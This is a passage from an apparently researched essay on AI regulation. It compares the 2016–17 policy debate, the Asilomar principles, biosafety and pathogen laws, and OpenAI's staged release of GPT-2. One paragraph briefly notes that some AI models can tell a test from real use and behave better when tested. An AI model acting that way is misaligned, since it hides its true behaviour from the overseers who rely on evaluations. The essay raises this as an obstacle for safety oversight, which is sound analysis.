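Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, responded that it was too early to regulate AI, which was in its infancy. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) collected replies to Musk from several researchers and writers. Oren Etzioni called Musk's fear a distraction from the issues of jobs and weapons, and said that AI needs regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Martin Ford, who writes about automation, thought the long-term danger was real but probably at least 30 to 50 years away, and did not want the United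 States to fall behind China in the meantime.

Toby Walsh, who had helped present the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, thought Musk was alarmist about superintelligence but right about regulation. He wanted governments to regulate the "stupid AI" already in use, such as biased algorithms and systems that threatened privacy. He was not worried about later machines because he expected safety researchers to have worked out the necessary safeguards by then, which was a lot to expect from such a small field.

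### Six arguments against regulating early

*A law has to define what it covers. Experts do not agree on what AI is. A law on AI will therefore cover too much or too little.*

AI is hard to define. Scherer found eight definitions in the leading textbook, and the White House council noted that people often stop counting a problem as AI once someone has solved it. But a law could use a compute threshold instead of defining intelligence. Scherer wanted his proposed agency to keep the definition up to date, subject to the legislature's approval.

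The Stanford panel's other reason, that risks differ between industries, depended on the technology of 2016, when the panel found no "general purpose" AI and each application took years of specialised work. A language model can answer medical questions and also write software, so a medical regulator sees only part of what it does. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, describes lawmakers in the United States and the European Union converging on risk regulation for AI. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that policymakers increasingly wanted to regulate AI as a technology as well as in particular applications. Lawmakers had evidently stopped treating the lack of an agreed definition as a reason to do nothing, though they had not necessarily found a good one.

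*Judging whether an AI system is safe takes expert knowledge. Officials do not have it. They will block useful systems and approve dangerous ones.*

The Stanford panel worried that untrained officials might refuse a promising application or take the industry's word that a sensitive one was safe. The best reply is that governments can learn, and some rules help them do so. An agency that can require companies to report what their systems do will know more after five years than one that waits for companies to volunteer the information. The White House council itself predicted that monitoring would become harder if competition made laboratories more secretive. But this reply doesn't justify licensing, because an official who has to approve or reject a system needs that knowledge when making the decision, and in 2016 researchers did not have it either.

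*AI research needs little equipment and can easily move. Strict rules in one country make other countries more attractive. The country with the rules loses the research, and the world is no safer.*

Hagemann made this argument most directly and thought cloud computing had made moving even easier, but gave no example of an AI laboratory that had left a country because of its rules. The argument applies much better to rules on research than to rules on products, because a company that moves its laboratory abroad must still obey American law to sell in America. It also has little bearing on safety researchers, whom a product rule would hardly affect. If frontier developers moved, safety researchers would have reason to follow them, but the same rule might also create work that gave them a reason to stay.

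*Methods change quickly in a young field. Rules change slowly. A rule written early will tie people to a method that turns out to be wrong.*

This was a strong argument in 2016. Scherer explained that American agencies have to consult the public before making a rule, so the rule may arrive after the product has caused harm or become obsolete. Safety researchers disagreed about whether to concentrate on deep learning, so a legislature that had asked them for a standard method could easily have chosen one that did not suit later systems.

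A government can partly avoid this by setting limits on results and revising them as it learns. The American drone rule of August 2016, which the White House council used as an example, made commercial flying easier by allowing it widely for the first time. The rule covered drones under 55 pounds, limited them to 400 feet and daylight, and did not allow flights over people, but it left companies free to choose the software. Aviation officials planned to relax the limits as they gained experience. Anyone can measure a drone's altitude, but there was no comparable measure of whether an AI system would do what people intended.

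*Campaigns for regulation frighten people. Frightened people turn against the whole field. Safety research then suffers along with everything else.*

Musk's references to killer robots made this worry understandable. But alarm had also motivated much of the spending on safety research, including the grants that Musk funded in 2015. It may still have done harm by keeping some researchers away from a subject that sounded like science fiction. However, the argument is about how people campaign for a rule, and a legislator can propose a duty to report accidents without warning of catastrophe.

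*Compliance costs a large company proportionately less than a small one. Regulators rely on large companies for technical advice. The rules will end up protecting those companies from competitors.*

The Stanford panel came close to this argument when it worried about officials who take industry's word for things, and critics made a similar charge in 2026. In the 2010s, though, large companies mostly behaved as if regulation would hurt them. Google, Facebook and Amazon lobbied against being designated as critical infrastructure, arguing that this would lead to rules that slowed their product development. A legislature can also exempt small developers and academic groups. Regulators could still depend too much on industry experts, but having no regulator does not solve that problem, because the companies then make the decisions themselves.

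### The case for acting early

Musk argued that governments usually regulate after something has gone wrong, and that with AI this would be too late. Car accidents, plane crashes and bad drugs had never threatened civilisation, so society could learn from them. If AI could cause a disaster that nobody recovers from, nobody could write a better rule afterwards. The logic is sound, but how much regulation it justifies depends on how likely such a disaster is and whether the proposed rule would prevent it. Musk told the governors little about either. Scherer provides some support by pointing out that courts cannot set standards for a new technology until somebody has suffered harm and sued.

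Musk's argument about competition is better. A company that pauses to check its work loses ground to its rivals and has to answer to its shareholders. Every company might prefer that they all take more care, but none can bring this about alone. A regulator can make them all slow down together, so that none loses ground by going first. The argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, and it explains why sincere promises by individual companies might not be enough. Its main weakness is that an American regulator could not make Chinese companies slow down too.

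Walsh wanted governments to act early because AI was already causing some harm. They could act on a biased algorithm already in use without having to predict anything. The resulting rules might have done little about superintelligence, but they would have given officials practice at examining AI systems and researchers a reason to develop methods for doing so.

### What would Altman's proposals have done?

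Krzanich, Ford and the White House council all thought that regulating advanced AI would be premature, and we can now partly check whether they were right. Language models, which can do many different tasks without specialised training for each, arrived much sooner than most people expected. The council had listed milestones that might show general AI was approaching, such as a system that had learned to translate between one pair of languages and could then quickly learn to translate another pair or write Russian poetry. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate and write verse without separate training for either, though not always well. The council also thought it very unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years. Ten of those years remain, but the forecast now looks much less likely to hold.

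Suppose Congress had enacted Altman's five proposals in 2016. The judgements that follow are the author's own and benefit from hindsight.

Monitoring would have suited large language models. Training one takes a great deal of computing power, so officials could have found the main developers and asked for demonstrations. By the time such models became popular in 2022, the government would have had several years of observations. These would have had gaps, because companies would have chosen what to show, and users often discover abilities that the developers did not know about.

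Altman's second proposal, **safeguards during development**, would have done little about the early language models but suits later ones better. Keeping a computer off the network does little to control a product that companies then put online for millions of people. Reviewing the code would also have revealed little, because the behaviour of these models comes from billions of numbers set during training. The council had already warned in 2016 that people could not easily interpret such systems. Isolation makes much more sense for later models that can run programs and use the internet by themselves, as does requiring a person's approval before a system improves itself.

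Laws requiring built-in rules would have been a poor fit for language models. Developers do train these models to follow written principles, but this only makes good behaviour more likely, so nobody could have guaranteed compliance with a law requiring that a system never harm humanity. Altman also wanted the first superhuman system to detect others being developed, which has little to do with how people built or used language models.

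Research funding would have fitted best, because it did not depend on guessing the right technology. One per cent of the federal AI research budget for 2015 would have been $11 million, more than three times what the whole safety field spent that year. Some of the money would have gone to theoretical work with little bearing on language models, but it would also have trained people who could change direction later. Reserving it for groups that complied could have caused trouble if officials had applied the built-in rules to small experiments.

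**The long-term plan** was too vague to test.

The people who called regulation premature were largely right about rules that told developers how to design a system. They were wrong, or at least much less right, about monitoring the leading laboratories and funding research. Scherer's ideas were also partly right. He suggested that agencies might set standards requiring AI systems to stay limited to specified activities or remain under human control. Language models would have failed the first requirement almost by definition, but human control is still a sensible aim.

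The exercise is generous to Altman in one respect, since Congress would probably not have passed his list. The regulatory examples in the White House report were cars and drones, and the Stanford panel studied eight areas of city life, including transport and home robots. A general AI law written in 2016 could easily have been mainly about self-driving cars.

### The Partnership on AI and the Asilomar principles

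Companies and researchers also made some voluntary promises during the dispute over regulation. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that would study AI's effects and recommend good practice. Apple joined a few months later, and civil society groups shared the board with the companies. Members endorsed a set of tenets, including one about making AI robust and reliable, but they did not have to publish test results, spend a fixed amount on safety research or let outsiders examine their systems.

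Walsh thought technology companies were starting to regulate themselves partly to keep governments out, and he doubted that the job could be left to them. The partnership's history gives his doubt some support. It hosted discussions and wrote guidance, but it could not make members follow the guidance. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020 because it had not seen the partnership change the companies' attitudes.

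In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought more than 100 researchers and other experts to Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The participants drafted principles for AI, and the institute kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. Some dealt directly with safety research. Under these principles, investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use, and developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another principle was that systems designed to improve themselves should be strictly controlled.

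The signatories included 1,797 AI and robotics researchers, among them Hassabis, LeCun, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The principles went further than the 2015 open letter, which had asked for research without proposing how anyone should behave. But they did not bind the signatories. They did not specify how much of an AI budget should go to safety, and nobody was responsible for checking whether developers were cutting corners.

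In 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution supporting the principles, but like the principles themselves, it was not binding. Several people who had agreed to cooperate went on to lead competing laboratories, and by 2023 the institute was quoting its own principles to show what those laboratories had failed to do.

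## Two precedents from biology: recombinant DNA and dangerous pathogens

The biologists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 went much further than the AI researchers who drafted principles there in 2017. They had already stopped some of their own experiments, and 16 months after the meeting a government agency made precautions like theirs a condition of its research grants. People still cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves. In 2001 and 2002, by contrast, the United States passed laws regulating research on dangerous pathogens, and a group at Carnegie Mellon University later measured how that research changed afterward.

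### The moratorium of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have assembled from different organisms. By 1973 biologists could insert it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They mostly used *Escherichia coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. A gene for a toxin, or one from a cancer-causing virus, might therefore spread from a laboratory to the public, but nobody knew how likely this was.

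Researchers at a conference in June 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the academy set up a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. Berg had already postponed one of his experiments after a colleague telephoned him about its risks. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to hold off from two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

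The signatories could not enforce any of this, but scientists appear to have complied. Two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had developed a leading method for copying recombinant DNA. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* notes that they applied for a patent on it the same year. Some of the people who agreed to wait had money at stake, although delaying certain experiments by a few months was a fairly small sacrifice.

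The committee also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to set up an advisory body that would oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. This body became the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*.

### Matching precautions to risk

Participants at the meeting had to decide whether to end the pause. *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits* (Greenfieldboyce, 2025) reports that about 150 scientists attended, along with a few lawyers and journalists. Three working groups had prepared assessments beforehand. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the assessments covered plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass on), animal viruses, and DNA from more complex organisms.

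The participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of precaution.

| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection |
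| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes, where extra harm is unlikely | Entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from mammals or birds in bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria that survive poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Adding genes that could make an organism severely harmful | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weak bacteria |

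The organisers wanted some experiments postponed, whatever precautions were taken. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. The organisers called the risk levels "interim assignments" and expected to raise or lower them as evidence came in.

Their most useful idea was probably biological containment, which meant developing bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less. The organisers thought this could improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". The rules also gave researchers a reason to develop such bacteria. A scientist working with certain harmless pieces of virus DNA needed a moderate-risk laboratory, but could move to a cheaper low-risk one once safer bacteria were available. The participants agreed to share improved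 strains freely, so a small laboratory would not have to develop its own.

The rules on recombinant DNA are a good example of regulation creating demand for safety research and then becoming less burdensome because of it. Berg and his co-organisers wanted to know whether laboratory bacteria could survive in the wild, and whether recombinant DNA would make them more or less likely to do so. Molecular biologists did not usually run the experiments needed to find out, so the organisers called for collaboration with specialists in infection and ecology, who were better able to judge the danger.

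### From recommendations to conditions on grants

The organisers urged individual scientists to follow their proposals until national bodies had written codes of practice. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, setting four levels of physical containment and prohibiting some experiments. A university that ignored them risked losing its NIH funding, which few academic biologists could do without. Regulation had replaced purely voluntary self-governance after just under two years, although scientists had helped to draft the rules.

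Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow the NIH guidelines, though many did. NIH also had a conflict of interest because it was policing research that it funded and wanted to succeed.

The guidelines did not end the dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University was planning a laboratory for moderate-risk experiments. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings in the summer of 1976. In July the city council called for a three-month halt to work at the two highest containment levels, and later extended it. The council also appointed a review board of local residents who did not work on recombinant DNA, including a nurse and a structural engineer. After hearing from scientists on both sides, the board concluded in January 1977 that the research could proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few additional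 safeguards. The council made these requirements law the next month, for companies as well as universities.

The dispute delayed some experiments for about seven months, but it did not drive the science away, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Its universities were probably the main reason, but the case is still some evidence against the argument, made in 2016 and 2017, that strict rules make researchers leave.

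In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy, Representative Paul Rogers and others introduced federal bills that would have put commercial laboratories under binding rules too. Scientists lobbied against them, partly because they feared Congress would fix detailed requirements in law. Many scientists had also come to think they had overestimated the danger. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that June, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a cause of epidemics. None of the bills passed.

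NIH began loosening its guidelines at the start of 1979 and had exempted most ordinary experiments by the early 1980s, without having to ask Congress to repeal anything. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep rules easy to correct as people learn more. However, an agency that can easily relax a rule when the risk proves lower than feared can also relax it because researchers find it inconvenient. The feared harm did not appear, so we do not know how well the arrangement would have worked if the experiments had been dangerous.

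### The dispute over Asilomar's agenda

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told an audience at MIT in 1974 that the coming meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to restrict research too much. The quotation comes from GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetically modified food and so has reason to criticise the organisers. But it is consistent with their decision to keep biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda and concentrate on how to do the experiments safely. Critics argue that this left out whether scientists should do some of the experiments at all, and who should decide.

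Hurlbut (2025) makes a broader criticism in *Taking responsibility*. He argues that Asilomar's real legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation, not its rules, and that people now treat the meeting as a "near-mythic" precedent. He grants in the opening that this approach may win the public's acquiescence. But acquiescence is weaker than consent, and people who only put up with a decision may turn against it when something goes wrong.

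Defenders reply that the narrow agenda worked. California Curated's *Genetic Guardians* credits the meeting with preventing a public backlash and letting genetic engineering flourish. It quotes Berg, who thought the main lesson was that scientists "were capable of self-governance". A four-day meeting could hardly have settled the ethics of modifying human beings, and trying to do so might have kept participants from agreeing on laboratory safety.

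The claim about a backlash is too strong, since Cambridge had one within 18 months. The Cambridge episode is better evidence for the scientists' technical judgement, because a board of residents with no stake in the research heard the objections and reached conclusions close to the NIH guidelines. It does not answer the complaint about the agenda, because the board also mainly considered safety.

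Governments dealt with biological weapons separately. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states, came into effect on 26 March 1975, only a month after the Asilomar conference, which individual scientists had organised. Some risks were for laboratories to manage and others for states, so the success of one arrangement did not remove the need for the other.

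About 300 people attended a fiftieth-anniversary conference in February 2025. The organisers tried to make the group more diverse, and many participants were early-career researchers born after 1975. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2025) that in 1975 "a very tiny number of people" did this kind of work, so they could more or less keep it under control. The tools have since become cheap and widespread. He doubts that a meeting like the one in 1975 could happen again and now believes that researchers should not be the only people with a say.

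### Statutes on dangerous pathogens

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the American government lists as severe threats, such as anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus. Congress first ordered such a list in 1996, along with rules on training and on transfers between laboratories (*Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*). After someone mailed anthrax spores in the United States in the autumn of 2001, Congress tightened the rules with the USA PATRIOT Act and, in 2002, a bioterrorism law.

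The PATRIOT Act made it illegal for "restricted persons" to possess or ship select agents, according to the National Academies. These include people with serious criminal convictions and citizens of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. Under the 2002 law, laboratories must register the agents they hold, and their staff must pass a government background check. Unlike the NIH guidelines of 1976, these statutes apply regardless of who funds the research, and violators can go to prison.

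Laboratories with the most dangerous agents, which officials call Tier 1, face further rules. They have to assess each person's suitability before giving them access, install intrusion detection and hold annual briefings on insider threats, as *Trimming tiers* describes. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* adds that agencies such as the Department of Defense have stricter programmes of their own.

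A list makes it fairly clear who has to comply, which avoids one of the main problems with defining AI. But it can leave gaps. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* criticizes the rules on genetic material for covering whole genomes but not shorter sequences of concern.

Biologists worried early on that the statutes would hinder legitimate researchers. *Pathogen Security*, a review of the subject, cites a suggestion by Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that the rules might hold back work on vaccines and treatments, and so leave society more vulnerable. Researchers who do this work handle dangerous organisms to protect people from them. AI safety researchers who build deceptive systems to study them are in a similar position.

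In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an American army laboratory, described the effect on her work. In 1998 she had waited about a month for permission to enter a maximum-security laboratory. By 2010 new staff needed six to nine months to start training in a laboratory one level below. Her group had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany that came from an American soldier who had died. She did not attribute all of these delays to the two statutes, because the army had additional rules and other countries had passed similar laws.

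### Measuring the cost

Complaints like Hensley's show how a rule can slow one laboratory, but not how it affects a field. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for that wider effect in published papers on anthrax and Ebola. They compared the numbers of papers, authors, newcomers and collaborations between institutions before and after 2002, as well as the number of papers per dollar of American research funding. For comparison, they studied *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and is not a select agent.

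The averages come from *News Scan* (2010), published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The last column shows the earlier figure divided by the later one.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not a select agent) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

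The researchers estimated that select agent work had become roughly two to five times as expensive. But *Klebsiella* papers also became about 1.5 times as expensive, without any new security rules. If anthrax and Ebola research would have followed the same trend without the laws, the increase beyond that trend was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. These adjusted figures are rough because they rest on rounded averages, but they suggest that the laws did not cause all of the estimated increase.

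Even the adjusted figures do not separate the effects of the rules from the effects of increased funding. The anthrax letters led to both new statutes and a surge in funding for research on the same pathogens, while *Klebsiella* did not get a comparable surge. Suppose funding for a pathogen rises from $10 million to $60 million and the number of papers rises from 170 to 180. Papers per million dollars fall from 17 to 3. Paperwork could cause this drop, but so could spending on new buildings, unfinished projects, or less promising proposals that would not have been funded before. The team also could not match particular grants to particular papers.

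The interviews strongly suggest that the rules took money and time away from research. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant that researchers had diverted money to guards, cameras and walls, and that some said their work took twice as long. They also had to report exact volumes when moving small samples between containers in the same laboratory. But we can't tell from the interviews how much of the added expense and time came from such requirements.

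After 2002 the field as a whole had more papers and more authors, and new authors arrived faster. More organisations took part and they collaborated more, although Dias and colleagues had expected research to become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions. However, author turnover also increased, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*, so the field may have lost some experienced people while gaining new ones.

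The evidence on foreign collaboration is mixed. Casman told Grant that the rules had inhibited it, but American scientists published more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues than before. Joint work fell only in anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria, even though the rules should have affected that work least. Scientists might have avoided anything connected with anthrax, but the study does not establish the reason.

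In terms of the four channels, the statutes raised costs and restricted access, while the government increased funding and demand. The net result was more research at a higher cost. Without the extra money, the same rules would probably have led to less research, possibly much less. The rules were meant to prevent an attack, and counting papers cannot show whether they did.

### Limits on stem cell funding

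*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measures the effect of a rule on research more cleanly. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells, which come from early embryos and can develop into any tissue. Federal grants could pay only for work on cell lines that already existed, but researchers could still use other money to work on new ones.

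The study took important stem cell papers published before the decision, most of them between 1998 and 2001, and traced every later paper that cited them. It did the same for early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that scientists had discovered at about the same time. The funding decision did not affect RNA interference, so the economists used that field's growth to help estimate how stem cell research would have grown without the limits. They also compared the United States with other countries.

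Suppose, as a simplified example, that 100 American papers a year build on each subject before the decision. Afterwards the number for RNA interference doubles to 200, while the number for stem cells rises only to 130. Stem cell research has grown, but it is 35% below the 200 papers we would expect from the comparison.

The actual shortfall was 35% to 40%, mostly between 2001 and 2003. American stem cell research recovered between 2004 and 2007, but unevenly. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, apparently because they found other funding. The shortfall was also smaller for papers written with foreign colleagues than for purely American ones, since part of the work could take place where the rules were looser.

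The economists acknowledge that citations are an imperfect measure of research. Their result also depends on RNA interference being a fair comparison. It was an unusually successful subject, and its discoverers won a Nobel Prize in 2006. If American scientists took it up faster than they would have taken up stem cells, the method could exaggerate the shortfall. The economists reduced this concern by trying several other control groups. Despite its limitations, the design is better than a simple comparison of the years before and after the decision.

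A condition on grants can therefore do substantial damage quickly, even when it forbids nothing. The damage lasts longest for researchers with no other source of funding. The stem cell limits and the 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines both worked through federal grants, but biologists had helped to write the guidelines and mostly accepted the reasons for them. Many stem cell scientists disagreed with the limits and looked for ways around them.

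### How much of this applies to AI

Few laboratories were doing recombinant DNA research when Berg's committee called for a pause, so the committee could reach most of the relevant researchers through a journal and a meeting. There are also only a few frontier AI developers, and in that respect a pause among them looks feasible. But once a company publishes a finished model, anyone with suitable computers can copy and modify it. An agreement among frontier developers would therefore cover the training of new models much better than the use of existing ones. Genetic engineering tools also spread widely after 1975, but that took decades.

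NIH could enforce its guidelines easily because it paid for much of the research. No public agency has comparable leverage over frontier AI developers. If a government attached safety conditions to its AI grants, as NIH did with its own grants in 1976, the conditions would mainly affect universities, including academic safety researchers. They would not cover the companies training the largest models, just as the NIH rules did not cover the first biotechnology companies. That gap mattered much less in the 1970s because most of the work was in universities.

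Physical containment is harder for AI models than for bacteria. A laboratory can seal a room, filter its air and destroy its bacteria. Cutting a computer off from the network, as Altman suggested, works only until a company puts the model on sale. Biologists could also weaken a strain and test whether it survived outside the laboratory. AI researchers can work with small models that are unlikely to do serious harm, but those may not behave like large ones. Safety tests are also less reliable for AI because some models, unlike bacteria, can tell a test from real use and may behave better during the test.

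The biologists who agreed to pause recombinant DNA research in 1974 had much less money to lose than AI companies did by the time of the 2015 open letter, when those companies already had billions of dollars at stake. Berg and his co-organisers wrote in 1975 that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet. Boyer and Cohen had a patent application, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, but most of the scientists who agreed to wait were not giving up sales.

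The pathogen statutes would be most relevant to AI if a government listed dangerous capabilities and required a licence to study them. A researcher who tests whether a model can help somebody make a weapon would then need permission for the same reason an Ebola researcher does. A compute threshold would not impose this requirement on small groups that study models other people have trained. For pathogens, Casman recommended cutting the paperwork, starting with records of tiny movements within a laboratory. An AI law could similarly focus on who has access to a dangerous model and how they secure it, without requiring researchers to report every experiment.

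## Self-governance in AI publishing: GPT-2 and the NeurIPS impact statements

When AI researchers began to restrain themselves, they mostly argued about what to do with finished work, whereas the biologists of 1974 had paused experiments that nobody had yet done. Without a request from any legislature, OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared that people would misuse it, and in 2020 NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference, required authors to discuss the possible harms of their research.

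### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and could write several paragraphs of plausible prose, though users often needed a few tries to get a good sample. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

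OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was worried about people producing deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale, such as fake news articles and spam. It knew that other researchers could build the same thing, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It also suggested that governments measure the progress and spread of AI more systematically, which resembles the monitoring Altman had proposed in 2015.

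By May OpenAI had settled on a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions and looking for problems after each one.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Published the paper |
| May | 355 million | Gave partners the larger versions and published samples of text from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | Published a report and a model agreement for sharing unreleased systems |
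| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector for text written by GPT-2 |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with the model, how soon others would publish something similar, and what uses of the model it had already seen. The staged release followed Collingridge's advice only partly, because OpenAI could stop at any stage if it found serious misuse but could not take back a version that people had already downloaded.

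### What OpenAI found in nine months

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last increase was so small that OpenAI became more willing to release the full model. Another OpenAI partner, a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their cause.

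OpenAI also looked for real misuse and found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had done it. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. The delay might have prevented some misuse. But the 774-million-parameter version had been public since August, and readers found its text almost as convincing as the full model's, so GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

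Detecting GPT-2's text was hard. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's output, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. For example, if a website checks 10,000 articles, 100 of them machine-written, with a detector that is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds, it will catch 95 of the machine-written articles but also flag 495 that people wrote. OpenAI published the detector to help researchers, while recognising that it would also help people trying to evade detection.

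Meanwhile other groups were catching up. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes two replications by students. A student in Munich did not publish his model, but two at Brown University published theirs before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

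The software company Hugging Face, the start-up AI21 Labs, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington voluntarily followed OpenAI's example and held back larger models. This is the best evidence that the GPT-2 decision changed anyone's behaviour. However, one published replication was enough to defeat the purpose of withholding GPT-2.

Coordination was much harder for OpenAI than it had been for Berg's committee in 1974. OpenAI concluded that it was "difficult, but possible". It often did not know whom to contact at another organisation, and neither side could discuss an unreleased model without talking about proprietary work.

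By November, other developers had released larger language models, so withholding the full GPT-2 model offered little protection. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give future developers an example of a complete staged release.

### The case against withholding, and the reply

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported the day after the announcement that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively. Some called the model nothing special and thought OpenAI was withholding it only to get media attention. The announcement did attract attention, and it ended by inviting job applications. But a publicity stunt would not have needed nine months of research with outside partners, and OpenAI had predicted in its charter almost a year earlier that safety concerns would lead it to publish less.

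The complaint about access is stronger. A wealthy laboratory could train its own GPT-2, so the policy mainly kept out researchers who could not afford to. OpenAI's report raises the question of whether this was fair to researchers with little computing power. Four partner institutions studied the larger versions, while everyone else had the smaller ones and about 250,000 text samples per model for each sampling method. The samples were useful for work on detection, but researchers could not use them to retrain a model or test how it responded to new prompts.

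OpenAI also chose which partners got early access to GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposes that a neutral "staged release board" make this choice rather than the developer. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published something unflattering.

Defenders replied that the field needed practice. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, argued that considering misuse before release was the only sustainable way to make progress in AI. OpenAI likewise expected the problem to grow as models improved. On this view, withholding the full model could be right even if GPT-2 was fairly harmless, because researchers would have a procedure ready when they built a more dangerous model.

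Practicing a procedure helps only if developers can carry it out later. In 2022 Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, first letting people use it on hosted computers and then publishing the weights (the trained parameters). Someone leaked the weights after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The company lacked the security to keep to its schedule.

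OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, its 2020 successor to GPT-2, private and sold access through its own servers. This let it cut off users who misused the model, which it could not do with downloaded copies of GPT-2. But outside researchers no longer had a date when they would get the full model.

### The NeurIPS statements of 2020

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering positive and negative consequences. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it did not apply if their work was very theoretical. The organisers told authors that they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also that they might reject papers on ethical grounds.

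The blog Computational Complexity (2021) quotes the NeurIPS chairs, who reported that 13 papers had gone through ethics review. The chairs rejected four for ethical reasons and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset or discussing the risks more clearly.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words and the mean was 169, about seven sentences. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable".

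About 10% of the papers effectively opted out. The researchers treated any statement over 60 words as a real attempt and judged the 361 shorter ones by hand. They found 74 of these ambiguous and counted 45 of the 74 as opting out. However they had classified the ambiguous statements, the share would have been between 7% and 11%, so these judgements had little effect on the result. A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of papers on applications.

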